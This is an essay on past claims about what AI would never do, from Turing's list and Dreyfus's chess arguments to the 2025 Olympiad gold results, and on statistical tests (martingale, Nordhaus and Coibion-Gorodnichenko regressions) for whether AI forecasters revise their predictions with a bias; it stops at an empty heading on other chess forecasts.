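# Claims about what AI will not do, and how forecasters revised them

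## What counts as a claim about AI's limits, and what biased revision means

Since the 1950s scientists, philosophers and professional forecasters have predicted that artificial intelligence (AI) would never do certain things, or would not do them for decades, and machines have since done many of them. In 2022 a forecasting tournament asked participants when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school-age mathematicians. In July 2025 a model from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold, as Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that forecasters with a proven record had given this result a probability of 2.3%, and specialists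 8.6%.

One miss proves little, since an event with a 2.3% chance happens about once in 43 tries. The harder question is whether AI forecasters revise with a bias, meaning that they repeatedly miss on the same side and correct themselves by too little each time, so that an onlooker could predict the direction of their next correction. Three definitions help in looking for this bias. A claim of a limit is a statement that AI cannot do a named thing, or will not do it before some date. A milestone is an achievement that can be dated, such as the Olympiad gold. A forecast revision is the change between consecutive forecasts of the same thing by the same person or group.

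The answer matters in practice because people time precautions by such forecasts. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have safety frameworks that require stricter safeguards once a specific dangerous capability appears. These safeguards take time to build, so somebody has to guess when the capability will come. Research plans depend on the same guesses. A funder who expects present methods to stall has reason to spread money over other methods, while one who expects human-level systems by about 2030 has reason to pay for safety work now. In policy exercises held in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how much lead time they thought they had. If lawmakers rely on forecasts that put a capability too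 late, the law will come too late, while forecasts that put it too early may lead them to impose needless burdens.

### Four kinds of claim

One kind of claim about AI's limits is that something is *impossible in principle*, meaning that no machine will ever do it, however it is built. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, recounts that some of the closest critics of Alan Turing, the British mathematician who in 1950 proposed testing machines by conversation, held such a view of language. A single machine that does the thing, by any means, refutes a claim of this kind, provided the claim names something observable. Togelius (2020), in *A very short history of some times we solved AI*, answers "Probably never" when he asks when real general AI will arrive, yet he also thinks it very likely that people could build a computer with roughly a human's set of capabilities.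 He doubts whether general intelligence exists, in humans or anywhere else. No performance by a machine could settle that, so his answer does not belong in a record of forecasts.

Other claims are that something is *impossible by a given method*. The best-known current example comes from Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for years Meta's chief AI scientist. He argues that large language models, which produce text one piece at a time, cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world, grounding in the senses and the ability to plan. Sarma and colleagues also quote his view that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade". The two statements are consistent because he expects a different design to reach that level. Only a large language model that reached human-level intelligence would refute his claim.

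In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems reached the silver standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with 28 points, but experts had to translate the problems into formal languages that a computer can check, and the computation took two to three days. That result did not refute the claim that a language model could not write Olympiad proofs in ordinary prose. Luong and Lockhart report that the 2025 system worked from the official problem statements in natural language and finished within the contest's 4.5 hours. Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei on a similar result, reached without tools or internet access. The 2025 results refute the claim about prose, but it is debatable whether they refute a claim about *scaling*, meaning the same kind of training with more data and more computing power. Google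 DeepMind also trained its model on theorem-proving data with new reinforcement learning techniques, had it explore several solutions in parallel, and supplied worked solutions and general hints. Anyone who makes a claim about a method therefore has to define beforehand what the method includes, because otherwise any success can count as a departure from it.

A third sort of claim is that AI will not do something before a given date. It is wrong if AI does the thing earlier, and right if the date passes first. Such a claim doesn't include a degree of confidence, so someone who says "not before 2030" may be 60% sure or 99% sure, and nobody can tell afterwards which forecaster deserved to be believed. "Not before" and "never" claims can fail only by predicting progress that is too slow, so a list of failed limits will look one-sided even if the people who study AI have no bias. The list is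 informative only when compared with predictions that machines *will* do something by some year, which can fail only by predicting progress that is too fast.

Finally, a forecaster can give *a probability by a date*. In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two long-standing writers on AI risk, disagreed about whether an AI would be able to win Olympiad gold by 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Christiano later set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Neither outcome could prove either forecast wrong, since both probabilities allow for either result, but each outcome favors one forecaster by a definite amount. If an AI reached gold by then, a reader who had trusted both men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight, because he had given that outcome twice the probability (16% against 8%). If no AI did, the reader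 should give Christiano only about 1.1 times the weight, because he had given that outcome 92% against Yudkowsky's 84%. Christiano added that it would be reasonable to move less than this, because neither of them had thought about the question very carefully.

Of the four, only a probability can be checked for calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About one in ten of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10% will happen. Checking this takes many forecasts, so one Olympiad is not enough. A median date is also a probability, since a group whose median for a milestone is 2047 gives it a 50% chance by that year.

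### How forecasts get settled

Forecast questions are settled, or resolved, by their stated criteria, and small differences in those criteria can decide the answer. The original challenge behind the Christiano and Yudkowsky exchange required the developers to release the AI as open source before the contest began. Yudkowsky objected that this condition could make the statement false even if the technical ability existed, and he stood by his figure for the ability alone. The forecasting platform Metaculus kept the condition in its own question, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021). The medal-level results of July 2025 could not settle that question because neither company had released its model openly. Two forecasters with the same view of the technology could therefore have ended up on opposite sides of the result.

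When a question's criteria are met, the platform can compare the forecast with the outcome. *When will an AI win a Gold Medal* (qumeric, 2022), a question about the equivalent programming contest, resolved with the date 3 February 2025. The participants' combined estimate was 28 November 2025, about ten months too late.

Many AI questions concern a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Benchmarks make these questions easier to resolve clearly, but they become less informative as scores approach the maximum. MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when the language model GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4%, and later models clustered in the high 80s. Sarma and colleagues give this as an example of saturation, when scores are so high that the benchmark no longer shows progress. A forecaster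 who looks only at a saturated test may wrongly conclude that AI has stopped improving. The Olympiad is nearly saturated too. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) reported that models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had each earned full marks on the 2026 problems. Benchmarks can also overstate progress. If test questions have leaked into a model's training data, its score can rise without any gain in the ability the test was meant to measure.

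Longer-range forecasts usually concern high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some researchers have used the same label for a much weaker standard, machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. Wording greatly affects the forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

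The people who answer such questions fall roughly into two groups: domain experts, who know the technology, and superforecasters, who have a record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, usually on other subjects. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding which skill matters more for long-range AI questions, and they warn that good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to long, vague ones.

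Both groups need something to beat. A trend baseline is a mechanical forecast that extends the recent trend, as if with a ruler, and it shows whether human judgment added anything. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* has a small example. The median forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, fell 20 percentage points short of the actual score. Judging by the few dozen respondents who gave reasons, one likely cause was that people remarked on how hard the test was and did not extend the existing trend. (Another was that they expected laboratories to be shy of publishing high scores.)

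### The AI effect and moving goalposts

Gonçalves defines the "AI effect" as the tendency to assume that a task requires intelligence while machines fail at it, and to decide that it doesn't once a machine succeeds. Turing had noticed something similar by 1948. He wrote that whether we see intelligence in an object depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the object, and that someone who has worked out the rules of its behavior will see no intelligence in it. Gonçalves takes this to be one reason why Turing wanted ordinary people, not experts on machines, as the judges in his test.

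The common complaint is that critics move the goalposts. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) gives the examples of conversation and translation, which were unquestioned signs of intelligence until computers managed them, and notes that such redefinitions can look like a deliberate effort to exclude machines. It also offers a kinder reading, that the tests change because people understand intelligence better. Togelius defends this reading. He argues that each success teaches us something about the task, and that GPT-3 showed a system can produce coherent text, at least on the surface, without being generally intelligent. He also warns that AI researchers will lose their audience if they greet every breakthrough as the arrival of real AI. Gonçalves is less forgiving of the critics, and asks who would have claimed, before machines mastered language, that it needed no intelligence.

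Both readings fit some cases, and the date of the objection helps separate them. In 1949 the critics Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi dismissed chess as a test because it was bound by rules, and asked for mastery of language instead. This was fair, because they objected decades before a machine beat the world chess champion and named a replacement test that could prove them wrong. A comment beneath *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* was also fair. In it, a former jury member of another mathematics contest explained that existing equation solvers should handle most Olympiad geometry, and that a specialized program might score 35 points on the 2015 paper while being nowhere near able to solve the hardest problem. Discounting a gold medal won that way would have been a lesson learned. Google DeepMind's model did score exactly 35, but it wrote out proofs in prose, so this discount does not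 apply. Just before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* likewise separated results that might cause excitement from results that would tell observers something new.

An objection raised only after an AI succeeds, with no new test, is much closer to evasion. "It was only brute force" is often such an objection, unless the speaker had ruled out brute force beforehand. A better response is to publish a harder test, because its makers can then be proved wrong again, which a bare redefinition does not allow. François Chollet designed the ARC benchmark in 2019 to measure reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles. After OpenAI's o3 model had partly overcome it, he and colleagues issued a second version that kept the format, made brute-force strategies less effective and used human results to set the difficulty. By February 2026 the best model scored roughly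 85% on this type of test.

None of this should change the record of forecasts. If someone said no machine would do a task, and a machine then did it under the terms they gave, the claim was wrong, regardless of what people now think the task required. A later claim that machines will not do something harder is a new claim with its own date.

### Three patterns that look alike

*One-sided error* means that forecasts miss in the same direction on average, for example by predicting milestones too late. Detecting it requires many milestones with known outcomes. The milestones should also be reasonably independent, but in AI they rarely are. One advance in training can raise scores in mathematics, coding and science within the same year, so a dozen missed forecasts may all result from one unexpected advance.

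An observer can look for *repeated revisions in the same direction* on a single question before anyone knows the answer. In 2020, the median Metaculus forecast for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as a human across most work, was about 2070. By early 2026, it was about 2033. An older pattern ran in the opposite direction. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of historical predictions, based on limited data, in which forecasters tended to place such a system 15 to 25 years away whenever they were asked. A person who gave the same number of years every year would move the predicted date one year later each time.

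*A change in what the milestone means* can look like either of these. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a median date of 2060 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), while Metaculus's date of 2033 is based on criteria that are easier to meet. Treating the two dates as forecasts of the same milestone would suggest a 27-year revision that no forecaster made.

Either pattern can also occur without the other. A forecaster who answers each question only once may still be too slow every time. Another may move an estimate earlier year after year simply because each year's news unexpectedly pointed to an earlier date. Serial bias means that errors or revisions can be predicted from earlier ones, so a long run of revisions is evidence of it only if someone who knew the earlier revisions could have predicted the next.

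## What the revisions of an unbiased forecaster look like

An unbiased forecaster may change her mind often, but she expects the changes to average out to zero. If she gives a milestone a 30% chance today and expects to give it 40% next month, she already has a reason to say 40%. Economists and statisticians have turned this idea into tests that anyone can run on past forecasts.

### The martingale property

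Suppose a laboratory will publish a test result next month. A good result would raise the forecaster's probability from 30% to 60%, and a poor one would lower it to 20%. These numbers are consistent only if she gives the good result a 25% chance, since 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%. If she thinks the two results are equally likely, she expects her probability to be 40% next month, so her current 30% is too low by her own estimates.

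Writing p(t) for her probability at time t, the rule is

E[ p(t+1) | everything known at t ] = p(t).

An unbiased forecaster's successive probabilities for one event form a martingale, meaning that the expected value of her next probability, given what she knows now, is her current probability. Foster and Stine (2021) derive this in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*. Let Z equal 1 if the milestone arrives by the deadline and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster's probability is the expected value of Z given what she knows. Next month she will know all of that plus some news. If she averages next month's probability over all the news that might come, weighting each possibility by its chance, she gets the expected value of Z given what she knows now, which is today's probability. Her revisions therefore have a mean of zero and are uncorrelated with one another.

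The derivation assumes that she forgets nothing and assigns the right probabilities to possible news. The second assumption is hard to meet. If she gives the good result a 25% chance when such results really come half the time, her forecasts are consistent with her own beliefs, but her forecast will rise by 10 points on average when the result comes out. A test on real forecasts can therefore detect both a mistaken view of the world and a reluctance to update, but it can't be used to distinguish them.

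### Nordhaus's test

The simplest check is whether one revision helps to predict the next. An observer takes successive forecasts of the same event, computes the revisions and fits

revision now = c × previous revision + noise.

For an unbiased forecaster, c is zero. Suppose instead that news justifies a move from 20% to 40%, but a cautious forecaster goes to 30%, then 35%, then 37.5%. Her revisions are 10, 5 and 2.5 points, so c is 0.5, and anyone who saw the first revision could have predicted the second.

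In *Forecasting Efficiency*, the economist William Nordhaus (1987) ran tests of this kind on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. Fifty of his 51 tests showed a positive correlation between revisions. If the forecasters had been unbiased, roughly half the correlations should have been negative. In an earlier version of the paper, Nordhaus (1985) argued that following the revisions of one forecast can sometimes give a more powerful test than comparing forecasts of many different events. *Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a similar measure to test whether language models hold too firmly to their first opinion as they reason, and applies it to forecasting questions and contested questions from a Reddit forum.

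Later studies of economic forecasts gave more mixed results than Nordhaus's. Franses, Chang and McAleer (2011), in *Analyzing Fixed-event Forecast Revisions*, collected estimates of c from about −0.5 to 0.5. Pooled growth forecasts for 18 countries gave 0.33, while a British institute's growth forecasts gave an average of −0.41. Many of the studies probably rejected c = 0 too often, because their standard errors were biased.

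The sign of c is also hard to interpret. A negative c may mean that forecasters over-react and then partly reverse themselves, but Franses and colleagues show that a forecaster who ignored all evidence and made an unrelated guess each time would also produce a negative c, of −0.5, because a guess that happens to be high raises one revision and lowers the next. In their model, a positive c usually means that forecasters under-react to the current period's news and over-react to the last period's, though several combinations of habits can produce the same value.

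Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) note in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* that an observer can check whether revisions average zero and are uncorrelated, but can't turn this into a formal statistical test without further assumptions about the revisions. They offer an alternative for forecasters who publish a whole probability distribution each time, but few AI forecasts on record include one.

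### Comparing revisions with errors

Once outcomes are known, a second regression becomes possible. The economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko introduced it in 2015, and Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, explain and extend it. The equation is

error = a + b × revision,

where the error is the outcome minus the current forecast. If b is positive, outcomes tend to be above the forecast after forecasters revise upward, and below it after they revise downward. They moved in the right direction and stopped too soon, which is under-reaction. If b is negative, they moved too far.

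In the noisy-information model that Coibion and Gorodnichenko used, the size of b depends on how far forecasters move toward the forecast that full information would justify. Clements (2019) describes the forecasters in this model as seeing only noisy signals of the truth but making the best possible use of them. Suppose full information would justify raising an inflation forecast from 2% to 4%, and the average forecaster covers a share G of that distance. The revision is then 2G points, and the average forecast remains 2(1 − G) points short of 4%. The outcome differs from 4% only by chance, so the expected error is also 2(1 − G) points. Dividing the expected error by the revision gives b = (1 − G)/G. When b = 1, G is one half, so forecasters have moved half way, and an observer should expect the outcome to lie as far beyond their new forecast as the new forecast lies beyond the old one.

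For US inflation, Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated b at 1.2, so forecasters had moved about 45% of the way. Their average estimate of b over 13 economic variables was close to 0.7, which means forecasters had moved about 59% of the way. Their earlier paper, *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?* (2008), used a different method and found that half of the average forecast error took between six months and a year to disappear after a shock to the economy.

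The other coefficient, a, matters just as much for AI, because it can reveal one-sided error even when b is near zero. Bordalo and colleagues report that from 1992 to 2016 the ten-year US Treasury rate was on average half a percentage point below the consensus of professional forecasters, probably because rates fell for decades and forecasters adjusted only partly to the trend. Yet b for the same series was −0.02, so the size of the latest revision was almost no help in predicting the next error. AI forecasters facing a long upward trend could fail in the same way.

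### How a group can lag when its members do not

A positive b for a group's average doesn't show that any member is biased. Imagine many forecasters who all expect a score of 50 on some benchmark. Each then hears a different rumor about the true score, and the rumors are as unreliable as the forecasters' original expectations. Each forecaster's best response is to move halfway towards the rumor. If the true score is 60, the rumors will average about 60, because their errors cancel, but the forecasts will average only about 55. The average has moved 5 points and is still 5 points short, so b = 1 even though every member responded correctly. An outsider who sees all the forecasts can do better than any of them by doubling the average revision.

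Clements describes another model that gives the same result, the sticky-information model, in which each forecaster updates only occasionally, but fully when she does. If half of them update in a given month, the average forecast again moves halfway.

To find out whether individuals are biased, one has to run the regression on individuals. Bordalo and colleagues did both for 22 series of US economic and financial forecasts. For the consensus, b was positive in 17 of the 22, significantly so in nine. For individual forecasters it was negative in 14, significantly so in eight. Forecasts of nominal economic output, for instance, had a b of 0.56 for the group and −0.22 for its members. The typical forecaster over-reacted to news while the group as a whole under-reacted. (Unemployment and short-term interest rates were exceptions, with under-reaction at both levels.)

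Bordalo and colleagues estimate that forecasters react to news about 50% more than they should. If each forecaster in the benchmark example moves three quarters of the way towards her rumor when half way would be right, the group's average reaches 57.5. That is still short of 60, because nobody has reacted to the rumors that other people heard. Here b is +1/3 for the group and −1/3 for each member. If the members updated more, each member's forecasts would get worse, even though the average would move closer to the truth.

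Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, found that individuals also moved too much in a very different setting, geopolitics. They studied over three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 events between 2011 and 2014. Their test uses another consequence of the martingale property. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability until the question resolves. For a rational forecaster, this sum should average p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability, however the news arrives. For example, someone who starts at 25% on getting two heads from two coin tosses will, on average, show a total of 3/16. The geopolitical forecasters showed 20% more movement than their gains in certainty justified.

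How people react to news may also depend on how strong the evidence is. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people over-react to weak evidence and under-react to strong evidence, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. AI forecasters see many minor announcements and an occasional result that should change their view a great deal. If they follow the same pattern, a single value of b fitted to all their revisions could be near zero even though they make both mistakes.

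Even a well-estimated b may change over time. In *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH*, Frydman and Stillwagon (2021) ran the regression separately for 24 inflation forecasters and found that the coefficients shifted over time. They also show that b can be positive for forecasters with full information if the economy switches between regimes that tend to persist. Someone who measured b during a slow decade of AI research would therefore have little reason to rely on that estimate when research is moving fast.

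### Lewis's objection

Most people who suspect bias look for a steady trend in a chart of past forecasts rather than run a regression. Yudkowsky has written that other people update in "excruciatingly predictable directions", and that a sane person's beliefs would follow a random walk. Gregory Lewis, in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, replies that this standard is too strict. The martingale property requires only that the mean of the possible future forecasts equal the current forecast. If the possible changes are skewed, with many small moves one way and a few large moves the other, a rational forecaster will usually move in the direction of the small ones.

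Lewis gives the example of the 2022 French presidential election. In January, forecasters gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of winning. Anyone who believes this should also think the next piece of evidence will probably favor him. If it does, the forecast might rise to 63%, and if it doesn't, the greater surprise might push it down to 54%. The expected change is zero if favorable news is twice as likely as unfavorable news. Over several such updates, the most common path is a steady rise.

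The same logic means that forecasts below 50% should usually drift down. A forecaster who gives an AI milestone a 10% chance should expect that number to decline slowly towards zero most of the time, and occasionally to rise sharply. But someone who looks only at milestones that AI has reached will see only forecasts that rose, because they all had to end at 100%. A fair test also has to include the milestones that AI missed.

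Lewis also warns against admiring people who were ahead of the crowd. Suppose the crowd correctly gives each of ten events a 90% chance, and one forecaster gives each of them 99%. Nine of the events happen, so the crowd moves towards her nine times out of ten. She is still the worse forecaster, with a Brier score (a measure of squared error, where lower is better) of 0.196 against the crowd's 0.180.

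He accepts that sluggish updating exists and suggests checking calibration for it. If forecasters update too slowly, their first forecasts on a question may be well calibrated while their later ones become more and more underconfident. He guesses that weaker forecasters more often have the opposite faults, overconfidence and too much attention to recent news. The 20% excess that Augenblick and Rabin measured fits that guess. Nordhaus's 50 positive correlations don't fit it as well, although some of them could come from averages that lag behind the individual forecasts they combine.

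### A milestone with a 10% chance each year

Suppose a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year, whatever happened before, and the forecaster knows this. The chance that it arrives within five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If a year passes without it, the chance that it arrives in the remaining four is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The table shows how the forecast changes as the deadline approaches.

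| Years left | Probability | Change after a quiet year | Change if the milestone arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | −7 points | +59 points |
| 4 | 34% | −7 points | +66 points |
| 3 | 27% | −8 points | +73 points |
| 2 | 19% | −9 points | +81 points |
| 1 | 10% | −10 points | +90 points |

In every row the quiet year has a probability of 0.9 and the arrival 0.1. Weighted by those probabilities, the two changes average to zero apart from rounding, so the forecaster is unbiased. Yet there is a 59% chance that the milestone doesn't arrive in any of the five years, and an observer then sees five downward revisions in a row, each at least as large as the last. Nordhaus's regression on that one question would show a strong positive correlation. The correlation disappears only when the sample also includes questions on which the milestone did arrive.

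Her expected date of arrival behaves similarly. At the start of 2027, it is the tenth year, 2036. If the milestone does not arrive in 2027, the same calculation a year later gives 2037, which is one year later than before. If it does arrive in 2027, that is nine years earlier than she expected. On average, the date changes by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 years.

A forecaster who thinks an event has the same chance of happening every year, and learns nothing else about it, will say "about ten years away" every time someone asks, until the year it happens. For the same reason, always putting human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, as forecasters used to do, is not in itself irrational, though it looks foolish in hindsight.

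The example also shows that quiet years by themselves only push dates later, so they cannot explain why forecasters have repeatedly moved their AI dates earlier in recent years. The forecasters may have had a run of real surprises, such as unexpectedly fast progress on related tasks, or they may be biased and keep expecting too little from the next year's news.

Skew complicates this choice. Lewis points out that arrival times usually have a long tail of late dates, which pulls the mean later than the most likely date. As evidence comes in, the mean will often move earlier in small steps, with an occasional large jump later when progress stalls. For example, a rational forecaster might have a 75% chance each year of moving one year earlier and a 25% chance of moving three years later. At those odds, the probability of six earlier moves in a row is 18%. Such a run is only weak evidence of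 bias, but the evidence gets stronger the longer the run continues without a move later.

Large rises are easier to judge than long runs. A rational forecaster who starts at 10% can reach 50% at most one time in five. If she got there more often, her average future probability would be above 10% even if all her other forecasts fell to zero. For the 2.3% that superforecasters gave to Olympiad gold, the limit is about one time in 22. One such rise may be bad luck, but that explanation would not be believable if similar rises happened on a large share of unrelated questions.

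### Why medians can drift

AI surveys and forecasting platforms usually publish median dates, and the martingale rule does not always hold for medians. In the 10% example, the median arrival at the start of 2027 is 2033, the first year by which the cumulative chance passes one half. If the milestone does not arrive in 2027, the median moves one year later, to 2034, and if it does arrive, the median moves six years earlier. A rational forecaster therefore expects her median to move later by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 6 = 0.3 years.

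Medians can also drift earlier. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a milestone will come in 2060 and a 40% chance that it will come in 2030, and she will soon learn which. Her median is 2060, and it will either stay there or move to 2030. On average she expects it to move 12 years earlier, but she should not adjust it in advance. Her mean is 2048, which will rise by 12 years with probability 0.6 or fall by 18 years with probability 0.4, so its expected change is zero.

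A falling median is therefore weaker evidence of bias than it seems. Means are also hard to use, because anyone who gives even a small chance to "never" has no finite mean date. The best quantity to test is the probability of arrival by a fixed calendar date. It is the expected value of an outcome that will be 0 or 1, and Wilkinson and Ferro show that expected values taken from a calibrated sequence of forecasts form a martingale. The date has to stay fixed because a question asked every January about "the next five years" is about a new event each time. In the 10% example, the answer to that question would always be 41%.

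### The trouble with few milestones

Even with the right kind of forecast, a small sample of revisions is weak evidence of whether they are correlated. The standard error of a correlation is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of observations. With ten pairs of revisions that is about 0.32, so an observer could easily miss a true correlation of 0.3, about the size found in growth forecasts for 18 countries. The observer would need about 45 independent pairs for a correlation of 0.3 to be two standard errors above zero.

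Slow updating is especially hard to prove. Augenblick and Rabin show that very small movements in a single stream of forecasts can never be enough to reject rationality, whereas very large ones can. In the table above, the squared changes on the quiet path add up to only 0.03, against an expected total of 0.24, even though the forecaster did nothing wrong. As a rule of thumb, they recommend their standard test only for collections of forecasts in which the total movement is at least 3. Rational forecasts that start at 41% would reach that total after about 13 questions on average, but those that start at 2.3% would need more than 130. Confident forecasts that AI will not do something soon are therefore among the hardest to test.

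The usual remedy is to pool many events, which *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997) considers as a way to make tests more powerful when each event has only a few forecasts. Pooling helps less when the events share a cause, as AI milestones often do. If the errors on twelve milestones have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average is only about as informative as that of two independent milestones. Increasing the number to a thousand at the same correlation would barely change this.

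## Claims about games and language, from the 1950s to ChatGPT

Most people who made early claims about AI gave no probability, and many gave no date, so their claims can't be analyzed with a regression. It is still possible to read each claim in its original wording, check whether and how a machine disproved it, and see what the claimant said next. The original wording matters because some of the best-known claims mean something different in context.

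### Turing's list

When Turing (1950) proposed testing machines by conversation, he had already met so many claims about what machines would never do that he gave them a general form: "you will never be able to make one to do X". His sixteen examples of X include being kind, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly, making mistakes and doing something really new. He didn't say who held these views, but he noted that people usually offered no support for them.

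Turing thought that people were generalizing from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and built for one narrow purpose. In the same way, he wrote, most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He attributed many of the supposed limits to small memories. The complaint that a machine's behavior lacked variety meant only that it couldn't store much, and until shortly before he wrote, a capacity of even a thousand digits had been very rare. Turing offered no evidence for this explanation, but if it is right, critics should keep underestimating machines for as long as machines keep growing, because they infer the limits from hardware that engineers are about to replace.

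Machines did some of the things on the list quite early. In February 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described a chess-playing machine in Scientific American and wrote that its chief weakness was that it "will not learn by its mistakes". By 1965 Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which included a learning program, had beaten a former Connecticut champion.

Turing himself answered the claim about mistakes, arguing that a machine that is working perfectly can still draw a false conclusion if it reasons from experience as people do. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, made many such mistakes. According to *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a Communications of the ACM column on the history of the field, its errors ranged from basic arithmetic to subtle points of fact, and it never admitted ignorance.

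Turing's list of things people said a machine would never do included falling in love and enjoying strawberries, and no performance by a machine could settle whether it does either. Turing also expected the AI effect. He wrote that when someone describes how a machine could do one of the things on the list, listeners find the method "really rather base".

### What Taube and Dreyfus said about chess

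In 1960 Mortimer Taube, a librarian with a doctorate in philosophy who had invented a forerunner of computerized document search, wrote that machines "cannot play chess any more than they can play football". He meant that part of playing a game is seeing the board as a player does, for instance noticing at a glance that a line is empty, while a machine can only calculate that it is. He thought it was impossible in principle for a machine to play in this sense. He wasn't denying that a machine could choose good moves, so no chess result could refute his claim, though people have since quoted it as a failed forecast.

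It may still be a bad claim, since blind people play chess and nobody says that they aren't really playing. Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original sources of old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant maker, was also unimpressed by the book Taube published a year later. In that book, Taube argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about what formal systems can't prove, rules out machine intelligence, but he never explained why it wouldn't also rule out intelligence in a brain.

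In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for RAND, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess". He was mocking a 1957 prediction by the AI pioneer Herbert Simon that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The sentence was a reasonable description of the programs Dreyfus discussed, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960.

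Dreyfus made his real claim of a limit elsewhere in the paper, basing it on how programs search. The number of possible positions grows exponentially with each move, so a program needs rules for discarding unpromising lines, and those rules need definitions, such as when a piece is in danger. Whether a piece is in danger depends on which pieces defend it, who is ahead, who has the initiative and whether a capture would allow a forced mate. Defining those things precisely eventually requires the programmer to define which pieces are in danger, which makes the definition circular. Dreyfus concluded that a program must either use crude definitions and play crudely or get stuck in a loop. A human player avoids this problem by making each definition only as precise as the current move requires.

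He then sorted intelligent activities into four areas. Digital computers could handle rote association and simple formal games such as tic-tac-toe. They could handle chess and Go "to only a small extent", and everyday language was "totally intractable". Significant progress on chess, Go and language would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only known example. That claim is about a method, the digital computer, and goes much further than the sentence about amateur chess.

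In 1967 Dreyfus lost a chess game to a program by Richard Greenblatt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) reports that Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur. The AI researcher Seymour Papert had arranged the game. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the moves with no comment except Dreyfus's phrase about amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction.

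In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) asked whether Greenblatt's program counted as a significant development. If it didn't, Papert argued, Dreyfus was saying only that machines would not play like champions, and he had no grounds for calling more modest hopes deluded. If it did, his way of locating the boundary had already failed once, and nobody could know where else to trust it. Papert also complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what one with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

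Dreyfus revised his view in later editions of his book. In a 1979 introduction, reprinted in Dreyfus (1992), *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he discussed CHESS 4.5, a Northwestern University program that had won the 1977 Minnesota Open against strong players. He called its victories "unexpected impressive results" and said that his earlier account of chess skill now seemed inadequate. He now argued that masters see a position as similar to ones they remember, and that no list of features can capture this similarity. He therefore expected some experts to keep beating even the most sophisticated programs in every field where expertise rests on experience. Over 14 years, he had raised the limit he set for chess programs from amateur play to the play of the best experts.

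Machines passed that limit too. In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games. CHESS 4.5 had looked at a tree of about three million positions, whereas Deep Blue could analyze 200 million possible moves every second, according to Distillations' *Thinking Machines*. Deep Blue had no general solution to the problem of defining danger, but IBM's engineers combined a grandmaster's knowledge of chess with enough calculation that the program could manage without one. Papert had accused Dreyfus of ignoring this possibility.

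The next day Dreyfus and another philosopher, Daniel Dennett, discussed the result on The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer. Dennett said that Dreyfus had once been sure no machine could ever play chess, and accused him of moving the goalposts. Dreyfus read out his 1965 sentence and replied that he had always thought computers could, in principle, play at world-champion level.

The 1965 paper partly supports both Dennett and Dreyfus. It puts chess in the same class as simpler formal games "in principle", so Dennett was wrong about "ever". But it predicts little progress in practice, and in 1979 Dreyfus still expected some experts to stay ahead of computers. Both are hard to reconcile with his saying on the program that "everybody knew" computers would eventually win.

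### Other chess forecasts

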